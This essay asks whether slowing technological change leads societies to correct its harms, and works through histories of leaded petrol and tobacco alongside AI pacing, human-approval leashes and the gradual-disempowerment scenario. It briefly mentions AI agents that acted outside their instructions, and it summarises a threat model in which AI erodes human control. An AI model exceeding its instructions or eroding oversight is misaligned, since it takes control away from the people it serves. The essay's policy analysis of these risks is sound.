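# Does slower technological change lead to correction of its harms?

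## The assumption that more time means more correction

New technologies regularly cause harm that their makers did not intend or foresee, and societies tend to deal with that harm once the technology is in wide use. Cars came before exhaust standards, and cigarettes before health warnings. Many people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) conclude from this pattern that if AI changed society more slowly, there would be time to find and fix its harms. This conclusion supports policies ranging from requiring a human signature on every important decision to the 2026 proposals for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. Those proposals include essays by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

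All of these policies depend on the assumption that slower change gives societies a chance to correct a technology's harms before they grow large. Correction here means a change in a technology or its use that removes or greatly reduces a harm across the exposed population. Warnings, studies and company promises do not count. The correction lag is the time from the first credible warning to the first measure that substantially reduced the harm.

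The strongest form of the assumption is that time helps because people use it to protest and pass laws. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises scenarios in which AI gradually erodes human control for including only feedback that makes things worse. He argues that real societies also reflect on a technology, organise against it and fight over it, and that these reactions can redirect or reverse its course. But his list of social mechanisms also includes counter-mobilisation and lock-in, where so much investment, habit and law depends on a technology that it becomes hard to change. These can just as readily work against correction.

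*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists technologies that people held back out of caution or ethical concern despite their value, including human cloning and early experiments in recombinant DNA, and concludes that slowing things down to leave time for care is commonplace. The list is good evidence that societies can slow a technology, but weaker evidence about what they do with the time. One entry is an American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

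### Change at the speed of human work

One version of the assumption relies on human involvement to slow change. If AI systems may advise, draft and calculate, but a person has to take every consequential step, then the speed at which people read and think limits how much AI can change in a week. That limit would be roughly the rate of change that human work has always produced, which courts, newspapers and inspectors have long practice in handling. A mistake would surface in one office before a thousand others had copied it.

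*Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Schulman, 2023) started from the opposite worry, that companies run by AI could operate a lot faster than companies run by people. Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, expected economic pressure to produce such companies once AI outperformed people at basically all jobs, and thought militaries and governments might go the same way. He tentatively proposed a "leash" that would require the AI to get a person's approval before doing anything of consequence, such as making a large payment or dismissing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons, costs and benefits rather than just click a button, and the AI might have to teach them the background and then quiz them.

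Schulman expected a lot of pressure to drop the leash, because it slows things down. (He thought the most serious flaw was that regulators would use such approvals to keep AI out of jobs it ought to do.) Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) similarly predict in *Gradual Disempowerment* that firms in general would probably lose out if they kept strict human oversight while competitors handed control to AI. So a society would have to enforce the human pace against the interests of whoever could move faster without it.

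Even a limit that succeeded in holding technology to human pace would cap only the number of decisions, and each one could still affect a great many people. One person can approve a software update for a hundred million phones. Human pace has not been much of a safeguard in the past either. People refined, sold and pumped leaded petrol at that pace, and it still did harm.

### Slow diffusion

In another version, society at large slows the change. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025 that treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. They distinguish between the invention of new AI methods, the building of products, adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the spread of that use through society).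 Invention may be fast, but in their view benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, which has to wait for people to change their habits, firms to reorganise and laws to change.

They use electricity as their model. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, dynamos were widespread but their benefits didn't show up in productivity statistics, because the gains came only when factory owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines. They saw a similar pattern in early figures for AI. By August 2024, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but that use made up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

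They expect diffusion to be even slower where errors can do serious harm. The software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis. Such failures make buyers careful, and regulators add their own limits.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not conclude that slow diffusion corrects a technology's harms. After a transport crash, they note, it is fairly easy to blame the product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once, whereas the harms of social media are extremely hard to attribute and the research on them remains contested. Even with cars, people did not hold manufacturers responsible for safety in the early decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also call the slow pace of regulation a problem even if diffusion never speeds up. If a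 human must approve every AI action, they expect that the human will approve actions without scrutiny or that the system will lose the market to a less safe rival. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic cut-outs.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, argues that slow diffusion also offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker does not need to wait for any organisation to adopt AI. Against misuse it proposes resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. It concedes that the American government has been poor at the ordinary lawmaking, funding and coordination that resilience requires. Even measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency rules and audits, had by then led to no concrete federal action.

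### Five steps, each of which can fail

It helps to break correction into the things that have to happen.

1. Detection: somebody notices that something harmful is happening. Latency, the delay between exposure to a technology and the appearance of its harm, can put this off for decades.
2. Attribution: researchers establish that a particular technology causes the harm, and rule out the other things that changed at the same time.
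3. An authority able to act. Where a harm is known but no public body has the legal power, or a usable power, to act on it, there is a mandate gap.
4. A reason to act. Officials or companies that could end the harm must expect to gain more from ending it than from leaving it alone, whether the pressure comes from voters, courts, customers or conscience.
5. A workable remedy, such as a substitute, a redesign or a ban that people can live with.

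*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, uses a coarser division into knowledge and control. Detection and attribution count as knowledge. The article describes control as a mix of technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. A society can know a lot about a risk and still have very little control over it. Climate change is the article's clearest example. Scientists have known the basic mechanism for more than a century, and they had confirmed its likely importance two or three decades before climate change reached the policy agenda.

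Time affects these steps differently. If somebody is collecting the right data, more years usually improve detection and make attribution firmer. But time alone doesn't give an agency legal power it lacks. And the reason to act may weaken, because every year adds workers, investors and customers with a stake in leaving things as they are.

### Three claims about slowness

People who say that slower is safer may mean that slowness reduces the harm done before correction arrives. Suppose a harmful product takes ten years to correct after the first warning. In that time, its use will grow about a thousandfold if it doubles every year, but only fourfold if it doubles every five years. Slowness matters even more if the product causes a disease that takes twenty years to appear, because fast adoption can expose nearly everyone before the first patient falls ill.

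But the arithmetic holds only if the lag is the same at either speed. If doctors spot the pattern only after a thousand cases, the slower technology will still cause a thousand cases before they spot it, but over a longer time.

A stronger claim is that slower change makes correction more likely. That depends on whether anyone uses the extra years to work on the five steps. The delay could also make correction less likely, because an industry can use the same years to gain customers and political allies.

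The boldest claim is that slowness alone is enough, because institutions will adapt if change is gradual. Few writers state it so directly. But anyone who argues for delay without saying who will look for the harm, or who will have the power to stop it, relies on this claim.

These claims need separate evidence. A country might halve the damage from a product by taking it up slowly and still never correct it.

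### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known reason to doubt that waiting helps. He argued that a technology is easy to change early on, but nobody knows enough about its effects then to justify changing it. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). His example was the car, whose design and use would have been easy to alter in 1908, when no one could have predicted the air pollution.

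*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) shows that the dilemma rests on assumptions about the order of events, what people can know, and who has the power to steer technology. It also notes that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. That vagueness is the central problem for anyone who wants to slow a technology down, because "late" might mean many years after invention or after wide adoption, and a slowed technology can be many years old before it is widely adopted.

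When a harm becomes clear only as people use or scale up a technology, finding it requires learning by doing. If lock-in also grows with use, halving the speed of adoption only delays both. By the time the harm is clear, as many factories and households will depend on the technology as would have on the fast path. Slowing down eases the dilemma when there is learning by waiting, meaning that information arrives with time and without wider use, as when toxicologists finish long animal studies or the first few users grow old enough to fall ill. But slowing down could even worsen the dilemma if lock-in grows with time, as habits and legal precedents tend to. Grace lists a related objection to slowing AI, which is that a delay now may do no harm but gains little if safety work is of little use long before dangerous systems exist.

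According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge's remedy was to choose technologies whose errors come to light quickly and cost little to undo, rather than to slow development down. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost". Keeping it low favours low fixed costs, many small units over a few huge ones, and several options kept open. He counted long lead times among the obstacles, along with large unit size, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. If a power station takes ten years to build, for example, the slow construction is part of what makes a mistake about it so expensive.

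Regulators have sometimes reduced a technology's harms after it was already widespread. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a common pattern in which regulators let millions of polluting cars onto the road and then caught up. Tighter controls cut the estimated yearly deaths from coal-fired electricity in the United States from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010. Catching up has gone best where scientists already understood how the harm occurred, even if the technology was new. It has been slow and bitter where they had to discover a new mechanism of harm, and also difficult where the harm depended on how people used the technology. The article places AI in another difficult group, technologies so loosely defined that rules can easily miss their target. It is optimistic about letting regulation lag and catch up, but says this works only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime.

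### Why gradual harm can escape notice

Slowness can also make harm harder to detect. If a drug poisons a hundred people in one town in one month, the cases share a time and place, which helps investigators find the common factor. If the same hundred cases were spread over thirty years and a whole country, each doctor would see at most one, and changes in diets, workplaces and medicine over that time would make the cause harder to isolate. Once nearly everyone uses the product, researchers also have few unexposed people left for comparison.

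Kulveit and colleagues take this worry further. They describe a future in which AI replaces human work and judgement step by step, and people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. They argue that people would not necessarily notice this and coordinate to stop it. The economy might grow fast throughout, which would hide the shift in power. Companies that profit from replacing people could spend some of the profit on influencing law and public opinion. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. If the paper is right, this harm would escape detection and also weaken both the authority able to act and its reasons for acting, leaving society less able to respond to a later warning.

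Jedlička objects that such scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. That is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes, boycotts and votes and argue that AI would weaken them. But he is right that opposition usually arises. Whether it arises in time, and whether it succeeds, is hard to settle by arguing about the future.

### Eight cases, and what they cannot show

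Eight cases offer some evidence. Leaded petrol, tobacco, asbestos and social media all spread over decades, and correction came late or remains incomplete. Correction came faster for CFCs, the refrigerant and spray-can gases that damage the ozone layer, and for thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects. Results have been mixed so far for two recent groups of AI harms, one involving chatbots and vulnerable users and the other involving AI agents that acted outside their instructions. These cases are useful because records show who warned whom and when, and because their outcomes differ.

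The eight cases are not a random sample, and they were selected partly by outcome, so they cannot be used to estimate how often slow technologies get corrected. They omit harms that nobody detected or attributed, which makes the record look better than it was, and faults that engineers fixed before anyone complained, which makes it look worse. A single technology that spread slowly and went on doing known harm for decades is enough to refute the claim that slowness suffices for correction. Testing the claim that slowness makes correction more likely requires a comparison. Because the eight cases differ in many other ways, they can support only a rough one, by showing at which step each correction stalled and whether the passage of time helped restart it.

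## Leaded petrol: a warning in 1922 and a worldwide end in 2021

The first clear warning about leaded petrol came before it went on sale. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark wrote to the US Public Health Service that lead dust from exhausts would probably stay close to the ground on busy roads, and he called this "a serious menace to the public health". Sales began on 1 February 1923. Lead in American petrol and blood did not fall substantially until the mid-1970s, so the correction lagged by more than fifty years. Algeria, the last country to use leaded petrol in cars, stopped in 2021.

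Lead was added to petrol to stop engines knocking. An engine gets more work out of its fuel if it compresses the mixture of fuel and air harder before the spark, but with ordinary 1920s petrol this caused a loud knock that could damage the engine. Thomas Midgley, a General Motors chemist who later developed CFCs, found that about a teaspoon of tetraethyl lead per gallon stopped the knocking. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey sold the additive through a joint company, the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation. The company kept the word "lead" out of its name and sales literature to avoid alarming the public, according to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chapter from the European "Late lessons" project.

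Clark's letter divided the Public Health Service. As Rosner and Markowitz recount in *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985), an assistant Surgeon General wanted experiments. The director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year, and that ordinary use of the fuel would show whether it was dangerous. He preferred learning by doing to learning by waiting, which was a poor choice for a poison that builds up in the body over years. The Surgeon General then asked the industry whether it had considered public health. Midgley replied that nobody had collected experimental data, but that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect.

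General Motors then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. A revised contract in 1924 let the Ethyl company approve the Bureau's papers before publication.

### The deaths of 1924

Five of the 49 workers at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant in Bayway, New Jersey, died between 26 and 30 October 1924. Another 35 had tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe poisoning. Newspapers soon uncovered deaths at two more plants. A speaker at a federal conference the following May counted 11 dead and 149 poisoned, while *Ethyl lead gas history* puts the death toll at 19 or more.

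New York City banned leaded petrol in any form. New York State banned only the concentrated additive, so a motorist could legally buy leaded petrol in Buffalo but not drive into the city with it. On 5 May 1925 the Ethyl company suspended sales everywhere, having sold about 300 million gallons. *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926) gives that figure. It is the report of a committee that the Surgeon General appointed after the conference.

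A cluster of sudden deaths had thus halted a national product in about six months. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that for the general public, by contrast, "conditions will grow worse so gradually", and lead poisoning would develop so insidiously, that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. Mielke (2018), in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, dates the remark to a speech on 21 April 1925; Rosner and Markowitz, like Needleman and Gee, place it at the May conference.

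Henderson thought the slow pace would hide the harm instead of giving people time to correct it, because no year would look much worse than the one before. In the longer passage that Rosner and Markowitz quote, he added that large numbers of cars would have been sold before people recognised the harm. He was predicting that leaded petrol would by then be hard to abandon. By 1950, Mielke notes, the additive was in nearly all American petrol.

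### One day in Washington

The conference took place on 20 May 1925 and lasted less than eight hours. The US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) show that Surgeon General Hugh Cumming opened by telling the delegates that no federal law gave his service jurisdiction over shipments of tetraethyl lead between states, even if it proved harmful. Henderson considered this gap in the law more important than the fuel itself. He pointed out that the government could already act if petrol were a food, and he wanted Congress to extend that power to other substances. The conference's final resolution did not include his proposal.

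Much of the argument was about what the absence of visible harm proved. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department had asked the state's larger cities for reports of illness from leaded petrol and received none. He argued that more than two years of sales should have revealed some poisonings. (Few people knew that Hayhurst was also a paid consultant to the Ethyl company.) Henderson answered that 999 out of 1,000 ordinary doctors would miss mild poisoning from inhaled lead. He said doctors in Danbury, Connecticut, had missed mercury poisoning even in hatmakers whose hands shook too much to lift a glass of water.

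Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati physician who worked with the industry, promised that distribution would stop "from that moment" if anyone showed an actual danger to the public. But he argued that nobody should discard so useful a material on the basis of opinions. The principle that sales continue until somebody proves harm became known as the Kehoe rule, and it prevailed for the next forty years.

Joseph Aub of Harvard wanted the opposite rule, that someone should first prove the lead from petrol was not poisonous. He calculated that if all American petrol contained the additive, cars would scatter 50,000 tons of lead across the country every year. The annual figure peaked at about 200,000 tons in the 1970s. Frank Howard, speaking for the Ethyl company, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and said it would be an unheard-of blunder to abandon it merely because of fears.

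Kehoe's rule sounds reasonable, and it might have worked if someone independent had been funded and required to look for the harm. The delegates seem to have understood this, because they asked for a committee of seven experts, an investigation paid for only from public funds, and a second public conference to hear the results.

The committee had about seven months. It studied 252 men, comparing drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol with others who did not, and with men from two factories known for lead dust. In January 1926 it reported that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban, provided that proper regulations controlled the fuel's distribution and use. Howell and colleagues acknowledged that this finding was weak because they had studied few people over a short period, and they warned that longer experience might reveal poisoning or less obvious chronic disease.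 They said the research must not lapse and asked for money from Congress to continue it.

The Public Health Service never did that research. It recommended a limit of three cubic centimetres of tetraethyl lead per gallon, and the Ethyl company agreed at once, which removed the pressure for binding rules. Sales resumed in 1926.

### Forty years of industry research

Kehoe argued that the industry should pay for further studies, and it did. For the next four decades, according to Needleman and Gee, the Ethyl company and General Motors conducted and funded all research on tetraethyl lead. Kehoe ran the main laboratory, which had started with a gift of $130,000 from Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors. His rule was that only proof of harm could stop sales, and the companies that would lose those sales were paying for the research that might find it.

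The research also had a basic flaw in its comparison group, which critics had already spotted in 1925. Kehoe had found as much lead in the excreta of men with no known exposure as in those of men who worked with the additive, and concluded that the amounts didn't matter. David Edsall of Harvard replied that lead was very unusual in healthy people, so something must be wrong with the comparison group. Kehoe later looked for unexposed people in a farming village outside Mexico City, but found lead in the villagers, their food and their utensils. He took this as evidence that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. But comparing two contaminated groups can hide a real effect or make it look small.

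Some of the ignorance had a more innocent cause. Mielke points out that before the 1940s no instrument could measure the tiny quantities of lead that mattered. This is a better excuse for the researchers of the 1920s and 1930s than for those of the 1950s.

A possible remedy became harder to find over time. In 1921 Midgley drove from Dayton to Indianapolis on petrol containing 30% alcohol, which also prevents knock, and praised it to his fellow engineers. Cost was an obstacle, since he put the price of alcohol made from farm waste at two dollars a gallon. By 1925, with money invested in lead, he and his employer were denying that any alternative existed. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol as unsafe. When Thomas Reed of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began studying alcohol fuel in 1974, he did not know anyone had worked on it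 before.

### How the correction began

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, challenged Kehoe. He had been measuring lead isotopes to work out the age of the Earth, but lead from the surroundings kept contaminating his samples. He developed extremely clean laboratory methods, then looked for the source of the lead. After analysing deep-sea fish, ancient mummies and layers of Greenland ice, he concluded that modern people carried hundreds of times more lead than their pre-industrial ancestors. In a 1965 paper he distinguished the typical level of lead in a population from the natural level. Kehoe's Mexican villagers had typical levels, which did not show that those levels were safe.

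Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal and recommended publication so that others could refute it. Patterson soon lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. But in 1966 Senator Edmund Muskie invited both men to testify at hearings on air pollution, and the government began to question the assumption that lead was harmless below the level of obvious poisoning.

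Time did help here, since the mass spectrometer Patterson relied on came out of the wartime atomic bomb project. But nobody carried out the 1926 committee's plan to use the following years to check the fuel's safety, so that plan contributed nothing to the breakthrough.

Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead from Gasoline*, recall that before 1970 no federal agency had a clear mandate to protect people from environmental hazards. The Clean Air Act of 1970 and the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) filled this gap, which Cumming had described 45 years earlier. Bridbord and Hanson were recent graduates when they drafted the EPA's first health-based limit on lead in petrol, a task they got largely because no one else was available. A lobbyist for an additive maker offered Hanson a job at a much higher salary.

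Carmakers' interests had changed as well. General Motors and Standard Oil had sold the Ethyl company in 1962. To meet the Clean Air Act's limits on other exhaust gases, General Motors announced in 1970 that it would fit catalytic converters, which use platinum to clean the exhaust. Lead disables the platinum, so General Motors, which had brought leaded petrol to market, now needed unleaded petrol in every town. A separate EPA rule required filling stations to supply it. New cars had converters from 1975.

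The EPA still wanted a health rule, partly because the converters would do nothing about older cars and partly because someone might invent a converter that tolerated lead. Progress was slow until the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, won a court order giving the agency 30 days to decide. In December 1973, during an oil shortage, the EPA issued a rule meant to cut lead emissions by 60–65% by 1980. It estimated that removing lead would take an extra 30,000 barrels of oil a day, while the industry claimed a million in a newspaper advertisement. Opponents also warned that as many as 50 refineries might close, but Bridbord and Hanson know of only one closure that anybody blamed on the rule.

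Ethyl and DuPont sued and won the first ruling, but a second ruling in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* upheld the EPA's regulation in 1976. The court held that regulation under the Clean Air Act "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm". It also let the agency consider lead from petrol together with lead from paint, food and other sources, which blocked the familiar defence that petrol alone had poisoned nobody. In effect, the court replaced Kehoe's rule with one much closer to Aub's.

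Regulators acted in 1973 on evidence whose limits they acknowledged. The best-known evidence of harm to children came in 1979, when Herbert Needleman and his colleagues published a study of milk teeth from more than 2,000 children. Those with more lead in their teeth had IQs about five points lower on average. A shift of that size across a whole population greatly increases the number of children with severe disabilities, though the industry called it small. Faster research would have helped, but the decisive change by 1973 was that an agency could act without conclusive proof.

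It is hard to say how much credit the health rule deserves and how much belongs to the converters. In the "Late lessons" chapter he co-wrote, Needleman writes bitterly that lead's poisoning of a technology mattered more than its poisoning of people. He also recalls a DuPont employee telling him over dinner that the company would not spend $100 million looking for a safer additive because its economists expected petrol sales to level off. With incentives like that, manufacturers would probably not have produced a substitute even with another decade for research.

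### The fall in blood lead

Reducing the lead in petrol quickly lowered the amount in Americans' blood. Between 1976 and 1980, the years of the national health survey NHANES II, the lead used in American petrol fell by 50% and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. The lead content of petrol fell from about 2.2 grams per gallon before 1970 to less than 0.1 gram by 1987, after the EPA's much tighter limits took effect on 1 January 1986.

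*Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022) reports that nearly 80% of American children aged one to five had at least 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in the late 1970s. By the early 1990s, fewer than 5% did. Limits on lead in paint and plumbing contributed to the fall, but blood lead closely tracked the lead in petrol from year to year. The review found that blood lead fell in every country it examined as lead was removed from petrol, although the two matched less closely in a few cities.

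Hair gives a longer record of lead exposure. In *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans*, Cerling, Fernandez and Smith (2026) compared old and recent hair from people in the Salt Lake City region. They found that average lead had dropped about a hundredfold since the EPA's founding, which shows how much exposure people had come to treat as normal. The study cannot isolate the effect of petrol, because it had only 47 samples and large local smelters closed over the same period.

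### New Zealand's two decades

In the 1970s New Zealand could measure lead accurately, copy foreign rules and buy cars designed for unleaded fuel, none of which Americans could do in 1925. It still took 22 years to remove lead from its petrol. *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline for controlling other environmental pollutants* (Wilson and Horrocks, 2008) begins its account in 1974, when a government advisory council called for less lead in petrol. New Zealand's petrol then had the highest lead content in the world, at 0.84 grams per litre.

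Scientists found high lead levels in roadside soil and in the air of central Auckland and Christchurch. In 1981 New Zealand's Toxic Substances Board recommended removing lead from petrol as soon as practicable. The Ministry of Energy and the chief air pollution officer, with support from the additive supplier Associated Octel, insisted on a national survey of blood lead first. They were applying Kehoe's rule, even though the American evidence was available to them. When an opposition member proposed a law in 1982, government members told him that the country's air was pure.

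Wilson and Horrocks blame the delay on successful lobbying, the lack of a precautionary policy and weak government institutions. Responsibility was split between agencies, and the health department had no specialist in environmental epidemiology. The delay also made the switch harder, because in the early 1980s the country expanded its only oil refinery with equipment that limited how much unleaded petrol it could make.

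New Zealand's newly elected Labour government announced in August 1984 that unleaded petrol would be available from 1986. In 1988, two long-running local studies provided strong evidence linking lead to behaviour problems and poorer school performance in children. Wilson and Horrocks find that such evidence had little or no influence on policy, and leaded petrol stayed on sale until 1996. New Zealand had detected the problem and had a remedy available, but for most of those years it had no agency with both the responsibility and the will to act.

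### Fuel for small aircraft

Ordinary cars stopped using leaded petrol in 2021, but racing cars and small piston-engined aircraft still used leaded fuel when Angrand and colleagues published their review in December 2022. At the 1925 conference, a US Navy officer had called leaded petrol the only satisfactory aviation fuel available and asked the delegates to do nothing that would cut off the supply. Henderson, the fuel's strongest critic there, assured them that halting sales to the public, as he wanted, would not stop its use in aeroplanes.

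## Tobacco: strong evidence by 1950 and decades of organised doubt

Leaded petrol stayed on sale partly because hardly anyone outside the industry was studying it. Cigarettes are a better test of whether a society uses time to correct a harm once it has the evidence. In 1950 five research teams reported that smoking was associated with lung cancer in men. The share of American adults who smoked did not fall to half its 1965 level until about 2005.

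### The 1950 studies

The two largest studies used the case-control method, which few doctors had seen before. Researchers using this method compare the past habits of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) compared 709 lung cancer patients from twenty London hospitals with 709 patients who had other illnesses, matched by sex and age and usually by hospital.

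Nearly all the men in both groups had smoked, so the most telling difference is in the number of non-smokers. Of the 649 men with lung cancer, 2 were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men without it. The ratio of smokers to non-smokers was therefore 647 to 2 among the lung cancer patients and 622 to 27 among the others. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives about 14, which, for a rare disease, approximates the ratio of a smoker's risk to a non-smoker's. Thun points out in *When truth is unwelcome* that researchers in 1950 did not yet have this calculation, and that such a high figure would have been hard to dismiss as bias.

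Two non-smokers is a small number, but heavy smoking was also more common among the men with lung cancer. About 26% of the smokers among them had recently smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the other male smokers.

Doll and Hill also checked whether their interviewers had biased the results. The interviewers usually knew which patients were thought to have lung cancer and might have pressed them harder about smoking. But 209 of the patients interviewed as lung cancer cases turned out not to have it, and their smoking habits matched those of the other patients without the disease. Doll and Hill were puzzled to find that smokers who inhaled seemed to be at no greater risk than those who did not.

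In the United States, Ernest Wynder, a medical student, and Evarts Graham, a surgeon and heavy smoker, found much the same. Only 1.3% of their 605 male patients with the main types of lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 14.6% of other male hospital patients. *Cigarettes and Cancer* (1950), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, named smoking as the most likely cause of the rise in lung cancer.

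The most serious scientific objection came from the statistician Ronald Fisher, who suggested that the same genes might incline people both to smoke and to develop cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues showed that if smokers have nine times the risk of cancer and smoking doesn't cause it, the hidden cause must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nobody had found a cause that met this condition.

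By then researchers also had evidence that did not depend on patients' memories. In 1951 Doll and Hill asked British doctors about their smoking and began recording how they died. The first results, in 1954, confirmed the link with lung cancer. Similar studies in the United States gave the same result, and together the British and American studies added heart disease, stroke and chronic lung disease to the list of harms.

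### A disease that took decades to appear

A machine invented in the 1880s made it possible to mass-produce cigarettes cheaply, and by the 1950s nearly half of American adults smoked, according to ABC News' *The rise and fall of America's deadly love affair with the cigarette* (2026). Doll and Hill described lung cancer as developing 20 to 50 years after people took up smoking, so for the first decades of mass smoking, most of the people whom cigarettes would eventually kill were still healthy. Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947.

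By the time lung cancer deaths rose, there were also more cars and more tarred roads, which Doll and Hill at first thought were the more likely cause. Some doctors thought hospitals had simply become better at diagnosing the disease. Smoking was also so common that, as Doll later recalled, people had stopped thinking of it as a possible threat to health. A small German study in 1939 had found 3 non-smokers among 86 men with lung cancer and 14 among 86 healthy men, but larger studies took another decade.

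Latency also led researchers to underestimate the harm. British men born in the early twentieth century were the first population to experience the full effects of lifelong cigarette smoking. Cancer Research UK's *50 year tobacco study shows smokers lose a decade of life* (2004) reports that the risks to the doctors proved much greater than first suspected. Of the doctors born around 1920 who kept smoking, two thirds were killed by it. Stopping at 30 gained about ten years of life, and stopping at 60 gained about three. Graham died of lung cancer in 1957, six years after he gave up cigarettes.

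If smoking had spread more slowly, fewer people would have been exposed before 1950, but the warning would probably not have arrived any sooner, because the evidence came from people who had smoked for decades. Detection also depended on official records of causes of death, which let statisticians see that lung cancer, once rare, had become common.

### How the companies used the time

The early resistance did not have to be organised, because most doctors and scientists smoked. Thun recounts that Graham's senior associate called smoking harmless while puffing on a cigarette.

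The industry organised itself at the end of 1953. Wynder and Graham had just reported that painting condensed cigarette smoke on the skin of mice for many months produced tumours in about half of them. In mid-December the heads of every large American cigarette company except Liggett & Myers met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and brought in the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers. They told readers there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promised that the industry would pay for independent research into smoking and health.

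The companies had reason to know that smoking was linked to lung cancer. In February 1953, Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, had reviewed the research for the company and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm the link.

The new Tobacco Industry Research Committee paid scientists to do genuine research, but much of it concerned the general biology of cancer rather than the effects of cigarettes. The committee's scientific director, the geneticist Clarence Cook Little, favoured heredity as an explanation for cancer. Calling for more research was safer for the companies than flatly denying the harm, because a denial could be proved wrong. It also sounded responsible, and there was always more research to do. The aim was to create doubt, which a 1969 memo at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson called "our product".

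Independent scientists had published first, so tobacco companies could not control the research. They tried instead to influence how the public interpreted the findings.

In 1999 the US government sued the companies under a law against racketeering. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against most of them in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), but cleared Liggett, the smallest defendant. She found that the companies' own research had confirmed the link between smoking and disease while they publicly disputed it, and that both main claims in the Frank Statement were untrue. The companies had argued that the statement's pledges were not false when made and that they had kept them. In a later opinion, *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2016), Kessler recalled that her ruling had contained over 4,000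 findings of fact and that the evidence of an illegal enterprise had been "overwhelming". A unanimous appeals court upheld the finding of liability and almost all the remedies in May 2009, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

This is unusually good evidence that an industry used delay deliberately. It does not show how many people would have stopped smoking if the companies had told the truth, because many doctors doubted the findings without the industry's encouragement, and nicotine kept people smoking even when they believed the findings.

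The penalty was light relative to the companies' profits. An appeals court had ruled in 2005 that the government could not use the racketeering law to recover $280 billion in past earnings. Kessler did order the companies to publish corrective statements, and the text she first approved said they had "deliberately deceived the American public". The companies appealed, and the version that began to appear in November 2017 left those words out.

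Asking for more proof can be reasonable, because regulators may otherwise restrict something harmless. To test how often that happens, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation, in a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. They confirmed only four as false alarms, including the American restrictions on saccharin. They counted a case only if later evidence gave high confidence that the product was harmless, so the true number may be higher. Still, false alarms that led to regulation appear to be much rarer than industry complaints about them.

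### The 1965 warning label

In January 1964 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General concluded that cigarette smoking caused lung cancer in men. Tobacco companies could veto proposed members of the committee, which made its conclusion harder for them to attack. The committee said the hazard warranted "appropriate remedial action" but left others to decide what that should be.

In June 1964 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, adopted a rule requiring packs and advertisements to warn that smoking was dangerous and could cause death from cancer and other diseases. Congress replaced the rule with the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965. From 1966 packs had to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", which did not mention cancer or death. The Act also barred states from requiring any other health warning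 on packs or any health warning in advertisements, and it stopped the Commission from requiring warnings in advertisements until mid-1969.

So the first national law on smoking and health also blocked stronger ones, and it helped the companies in court because they could argue that smokers had been warned.

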